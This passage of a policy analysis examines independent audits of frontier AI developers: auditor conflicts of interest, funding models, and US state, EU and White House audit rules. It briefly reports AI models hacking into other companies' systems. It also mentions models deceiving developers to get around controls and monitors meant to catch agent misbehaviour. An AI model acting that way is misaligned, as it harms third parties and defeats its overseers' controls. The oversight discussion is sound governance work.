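The comparison with finance has limits. US law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, so an accounting firm that loses one client can look for another among thousands. Only a few companies are frontier developers, and most still choose whether to take part in outside assessments. An AI auditor who offends one of them may therefore lose more than an accountant would. Unlike inspectors of accountants, inspectors of AI auditors would also often have no rule to cite when they find fault with an audit.

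An audit can be reliable even when the company being audited pays for it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organisation, to certify their products, and its mark appears on 22 billion of them a year. In the EU, retailers ask for evidence that a product is safe, insurers use that evidence to set prices, and regulators can order recalls. These checks give testing firms good reason to be careful. They would be weaker for AI, because an AI company's customers might not discover for years that an audit had missed something, whereas a faulty heater may catch fire within months.

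### Boeing's self-certification

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

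One lesson for AI is that a company's own staff should not have the final say on safety when their managers want to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues draw another lesson, that regulators without technical expertise can end up approving whatever the company decides. An AI regulator that relied entirely on developers to explain their tests would run much the same risk.

But Boeing's employees were using authority that belonged to the FAA, which could take it back. A developer that decides its model is safe under its own policy usually has no authority delegated by a regulator, so frontier AI starts from a weaker position than aviation did. Aircraft makers also have an unusually strong commercial reason to prevent accidents, because frightened passengers stop flying. An AI company might lose few customers over a cyberattack on people who had never used its product.

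### Why six clients are too few

Arthur Andersen had many clients besides Enron, but an auditor that specialises in frontier AI might have only six. If all six pay the same and the auditor has no other income, each provides about 16.7% of its revenue. In other fields, rules on auditors' independence typically treat a client as a potential threat once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and all six clients would exceed both limits.

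With equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. If the six developers pay $1 million each, the auditor needs about $670,000 in other income to meet the 15% limit and $4 million to meet the 10% limit.

Unequal fees make the limits much harder to meet. If one developer pays $3 million for a deeper audit while the other five pay $1 million each, that developer provides 37.5% of the revenue. The auditor would need $12 million of other income to meet the 15% limit and $22 million to meet the 10% limit.

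Competition between auditors concentrates each one's income in fewer clients. If three specialist firms shared the six developers equally, each firm would have two clients and get half its income from each. This is a drawback of the large and varied pool of auditors that Brundage and colleagues want, partly so that the field doesn't depend on any one auditor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for companies outside frontier AI. The second option seems better because auditing hospitals' chatbots, for example, would give a firm income that no frontier developer could threaten. Selling consulting to the same six developers would instead make the firm more dependent on them.

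A fee limit also does not address an evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. Even an unpaid evaluator could lose its whole research programme if the developer stopped cooperating.

An auditor's staff can also be concentrated at one client. In January 2026, Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 employees. Unless it has grown since, the six people it agreed to place inside OpenAI make up 30% to 40% of its staff.

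### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations including METR, RAND and AVERI founded in December 2025, has written minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its standard, AEF-1, covers both how evaluators work and what they disclose. As Brundage and colleagues and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe it, the main terms are:

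- **Access:** evaluators can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Computing and time:** evaluators have enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Autonomy:** evaluators control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. They can define their own metrics and decide what counts as success or failure.
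- **Payment:** the fee does not depend on the findings.
- **Disclosure:** evaluators reveal who they are, what they examined, any limits on access or publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

These terms address some of the worst arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report or a developer that dictates the test. The disclosure rules would also let readers see when a developer had restricted an evaluation. But an evaluator could meet them all and still rely on the developer for its next contract.

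Adan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AEF-1 can assess only evaluators who already have enough access to do the work. It does not assess whether other evaluators could get that access on their own terms, or keep it.

The forum's members also wrote the rules for their own field. They know which conditions evaluators need, but a body with no stake in the evaluation business would be better placed to enforce those conditions.

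### Which remedies address which problem?

No single proposal removes every kind of company influence.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees, shareholdings and contract terms | Readers can treat a conflicted report with caution | The conflict itself |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors who hope for a job at the company, or who recently left one | Fees, access and publication |
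| Standard contracts | Companies that shop for the least demanding terms | The company's choice of auditor |
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on one company's fee | Access, and the influence of whoever runs the fund |
| Assigned auditors | Companies that shop for a lenient auditor | Access and publication |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors | Qualified auditors with conflicts |
| Inspection of auditors | Careless or biased work | Any problem the standards do not cover |

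Disclosure is the easiest place to start, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Disclosure is most useful when readers have alternatives. For example, a hospital might learn that its supplier's auditor earns 40% of its income from that supplier. The hospital could then buy from another supplier, but switching would not help if every auditor had the same conflict.

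Standard contracts could do more, especially if they set a minimum period of access and let the auditor publish without approval. The two firms in the earlier example would then have to offer the developer much the same terms.

A more ambitious reform would change who pays for audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the field, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Because the forum is the developers' own industry body, the fund would need an independent board to prevent developers from collectively choosing their own auditors.

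A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving the fund after a bad report. It could be small, since a 0.05% levy on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million a year, about the price of a very thorough audit.

Insurers could also pay for audits. They have a good incentive to assess risk accurately, since they lose money if they underestimate it. But some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and an insurer has little reason to pay to look for harms its policies don't cover.

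A regulator or another third party could also commission the audit. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, already allows this. Auditors would have less reason to please the developer if a regulator assigned them from an approved list. But the regulator would have to match the auditor's skills to the job, and with so few specialists it might often have only one or two candidates.

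Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they called for progress by the end of 2026. The main agreements of autumn 2026, including the White House accord, mostly left developers to hire or invite their own assessors.

### Firms, nonprofits or governments?

Proposals also differ on who should do the audits. Some that CDT describes would license many private assessors, while others would create a single independent testing body or have a government agency approve systems before release.

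| | Commercial firms | Nonprofits | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Established audit methods and many staff, but often few AI specialists | Deep knowledge of a few risks | Strong in a few countries, though low pay makes hiring difficult |
| Access | Depends on the contract | Depends mostly on developers' goodwill | Often voluntary, unless the law requires it |
| Main conflicts | Fees and consulting work | Donors, and fear of losing access | Political pressure and national interests |

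Large accounting and consulting firms could partner with specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. But auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of a lawsuit could make auditors refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need outside scrutiny. The conditional safe harbor they propose for researchers would therefore cover auditors too.

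Nonprofits still need funding. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, according to The Decoder. Brundage's list of its funders includes current and former employees of frontier developers, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Several developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models. No donor provides most of its funding, and AVERI describes itself as a think tank that runs pilots rather than as an auditor. Still, an auditor with the same funders would need to explain how it kept them from influencing its findings.

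A government institute doesn't need fees from developers. The UK's AISI has an annual budget of £66 million, and in January it had at least twice as many technical staff as either METR or Apollo had people in total. Most governments cannot match these resources, and even AISI cannot easily pay as much as frontier companies do. A government may also want its own country's developers to succeed, or want to avoid embarrassing findings about a system that its army uses.

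A government-funded institute may still depend on someone else to run its tests. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The UK and Singapore led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models itself. They also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the necessary computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

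Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that private organisations can adapt and recruit faster, and that spreading the work among them avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Many of them work for organisations that could do this auditing, so they have an interest in the answer. The argument for speed is good, but it supports private testing more than letting companies choose their testers. A public body could assign private auditors and get much of the same expertise.

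### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer, and many own shares in one. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would increase demand for these people.

Suppose only 20 people can competently check a claim about a model's internal workings. Eight own shares in the developer, and another six left its staff in the past two years. A rule that excluded both groups would leave six people, some of whom might be busy with another audit.

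Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. Those employees might end up doing all the real work while the lead auditor merely approved it. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

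This compromise is sensible, but the ban on direct shareholdings should be wider. It covers only shares in the company under audit, so someone with Anthropic shares could still lead an audit of OpenAI and might profit from a harsh report. Excluding people with shares in any frontier developer would further shrink the pool of auditors, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly to become eligible.

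A shortage of experts is a better reason for temporary exceptions than for permanently weak rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. An accreditation programme could certify basic knowledge of AI and auditing first, then add specialist qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could work in limited roles while they learned.

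### Who audits the auditors?

Accreditation shows that auditors were qualified when they applied, but not that their later audits were done well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to write auditing standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. A government would give the standards final approval. The nonprofit could pay staff more than a government agency could, which would help it recruit people able to challenge the auditors' technical work.

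The inspectors would also need protection from influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They would also let more than one government appoint and remove board members, so no single country could control the body. This might make its conclusions more credible abroad, but governments that disagree about AI could prevent it from setting strict standards.

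Inspectors can check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it. If the first team found no serious weakness in a model's safeguards and the second finds one in two days, the inspectors have good reason to question the first team's work. If both find nothing, they may share the same blind spots. The second team would need the same access as the first, but a developer that voluntarily agrees to admit one auditor is not obliged to admit another. The inspectors would therefore need a legal right to that access, or a clause granting it in every audit contract.

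## Which laws and agreements call for audits?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, but the requirement does not start until January 2028. California has passed laws about who may audit AI, but they do not require any developer to get an audit. The EU's code of practice calls for outside tests of models rather than audits of companies. The earliest deadline is in a voluntary agreement with the White House, in which six companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

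These laws and agreements also give auditors different questions to answer. Suppose a developer's policy is to test each model with 50 questions about biological weapons and add safeguards if the model gets all 50 right. A new model gets 49 right, and the developer releases it without safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would report that the developer followed its policy, while one judging adequacy would object that the policy is far too weak.

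| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law | Law, but audits are optional | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary pledge |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | AI auditors | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Six companies |
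| What outsiders check | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model's systemic risks | Whether internal controls work |
| How often | Every year | No set frequency | For each new model, with exceptions | Left to each company |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Left to the contract | "Appropriate", usually for at least 20 business days | Left to each company |
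| Who sees the results | The public gets a summary and a redacted report | Left to the contract | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad finding | Possible fine | No set consequence | The developer must deal with any unacceptable risk | The committee oversees repairs |
| Compliance or adequacy? | Mostly compliance | Mostly compliance | Evidence about adequacy, but no audit of the company | Whether controls work, by the company's own standards |
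| Key dates | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028, registry by 1 January 2029 | Enforcement since August 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon or a cyberattack. The auditor therefore has no duty to look for discrimination or emotional dependence.

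The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. An auditor can report that the developer left out a topic or broke a promise it made there. But the Act does not specify how strict a threshold must be, so the developer with the 50-question test could pass the audit. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

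The audit does let the auditor consider adequacy in one narrow way. The same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor would have to consider whether the 49 correct answers made that statement misleading. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably cover only clear cases.

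The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

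The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the methods used, and a lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The audit rules don't entitle either office to the full report, so they will find it hard to tell whether the company redacted too much. The company must describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as it can without revealing the information it is protecting.

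A bad finding does not oblige the company to stop using a model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the penalty for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million or more, so the penalty for skipping a first audit might be no higher than the audit's price, and bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

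Most of the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both start on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began that day would have no record of compliance with its framework rules to examine, although California already requires similar frameworks. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first report until well after January 2028.

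Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no such auditing standards yet.

### States that do not require an audit

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An earlier version would have made them hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor's results would have gone to the state's attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed.

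New York's RAISE Act also has no audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) groups it with SB 53 as a law on transparency, safety and reporting. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. Developers in those two states therefore have to make promises about safety, but these laws do not require them to hire an outsider to check whether they kept those promises.

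In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors. His office called them the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, the journalist Richard Ramos reported, but most of the standards don't exist yet. The first law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating private auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. It must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. The agency will also write procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

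SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Companies have an incentive to do so because, if they are sued over harm from their AI, they can point to an audit that met the state's standards. The court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

The second law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. It also bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which testified at hearings on both California bills. The registry may come a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

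The June version of SB 813 dealt with adequacy more directly than the final law does. It would have created a commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards covering, among other things, whether a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose and for the people it affected. The final law has neither the commission nor the standards. It defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although IVOs must also have expertise in assessing risk.

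Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law, but it does not itself require anyone to get an audit or a licence. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Outside evaluation in the EU

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must assess and reduce the risks these models pose, and they can show that they do so by following the code of practice. Developers that do not sign the code must show compliance another way.

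The code requires developers to test their models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the independent testing if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it could excuse a developer that didn't search hard.

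The developer uses the evaluators' results in its own risk assessment. The evaluators do not decide whether the model is safe enough, and the code does not require them to check how well the company as a whole manages risk. The EU leaves most decisions about adequacy to a regulator, the AI Office, rather than an auditor.

The EU's penalties are much larger than those in Illinois. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

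### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
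2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Checking whether a control works is more demanding than checking whether it exists. If a company's policy is to monitor its agents, for example, an auditor would have to find out whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. But the company decides which controls to adopt and how strict to make them, so even a careful auditor could end up confirming that a very modest set of controls works as intended.

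The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the president's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. A company could meet the auditor deadline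 just by signing a contract, since, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules, also objects that the accord does not explain how to handle conflicts of interest, such as a firm assessing controls it helped design. The Illinois law may have the same gap, because it is unclear whether an earlier consulting contract would count as a "financial interest".

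### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would go further than any of these measures. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the company's framework, governance and efforts to reduce risk were adequate. It would have access to staff and unredacted records, and the government could refer the IVO's findings to the US attorney general.

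The FRONTIER Act is also only a proposal. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), its licensed IVOs would evaluate whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". To judge adequacy in this way, someone would first have to decide which bounds are acceptable.

If Congress passed a law with audit and reporting requirements at least as strict as Illinois's, the state could let developers follow the federal rules instead, without a separate Illinois audit.

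### Should audits be compulsory?

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned about AI models hacking into other companies' systems in 2026 only because the developers chose to disclose it. Anthropic discovered its own cases only months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Under a voluntary system, a company with something to hide can decline an audit. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

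The Illinois law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but this duty might not cover incidents like the ones that Freedman and Hadfield describe. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would usually count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An auditor might still find such an incident in the developer's records, but would have to mention it in the audit report only if it bore on the company's compliance or internal controls.

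Some developers also want compulsory checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it was too early to know what the standards should be. By June 2026, Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to aviation regulation and thought the government should be able to block a model that failed. Anthropic has a commercial reason to support such tests, because large developers can afford them more easily than new competitors can, but the companies with the most capable models also need testing most.

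The case for voluntary schemes is that companies will pay for audits if the law gives them something in return. The Omidyar Network, a supporter of SB 813, called the bill's scheme flexible and market-based. If participation is voluntary, a state can revise its standards as auditors learn, with less risk of locking every company into a bad test.

California's reward may be too small to attract many companies. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages over the next few years, and an audit costs $1 million. The audit is worth buying if a good report would reduce the expected damages by 10%, or $2 million, but not if courts give the report little weight and the reduction is only 2%, or $400,000. A developer that expects a bad report has even less reason to pay for an audit, because people it harmed might use the report in court. The scheme would therefore attract the companies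 that least need an audit. Legislators could offer full protection from lawsuits instead, but victims would bear the losses from auditors' mistakes, and companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Opponents of early mandates doubt that there are enough people to audit AI systems. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted standards for audits and professional rules for auditors to be in place before any mandate. These groups have a financial reason to object, since their members would pay for the audits, but the shortage is real. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that reliable tests are still very hard to build.

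Requiring audits too early could also make the wrong test permanent. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, because it requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets government bodies verify those disclosures. But if governments wait, auditors may not appear by themselves, since few firms will train specialists for work that nobody has to buy. Freedman and Hadfield expect a federal mandate to create a market for audits.

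The shortage of auditors and good tests is a much stronger argument against requiring audits of adequacy than against requiring audits of compliance. An experienced auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, and whether its board saw the result before the release. Deciding whether 49 correct answers are too many requires rare expertise and someone with the authority to set a limit. Illinois was therefore sensible to start with compliance and delay the first audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

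But compliance audits alone would reward companies for promising very little. One possible next step, included in Anthropic's proposed rules, is to require an independent evaluator to publish an opinion on each developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. METR already writes reviews like this for Anthropic. The evaluator could criticise a weak threshold without the law defining a strong one, and regulators could learn from the disagreements before setting their own limits. Such a law should also require developers to reply publicly, because they have so far given specific public responses to only a small share of serious outside findings.
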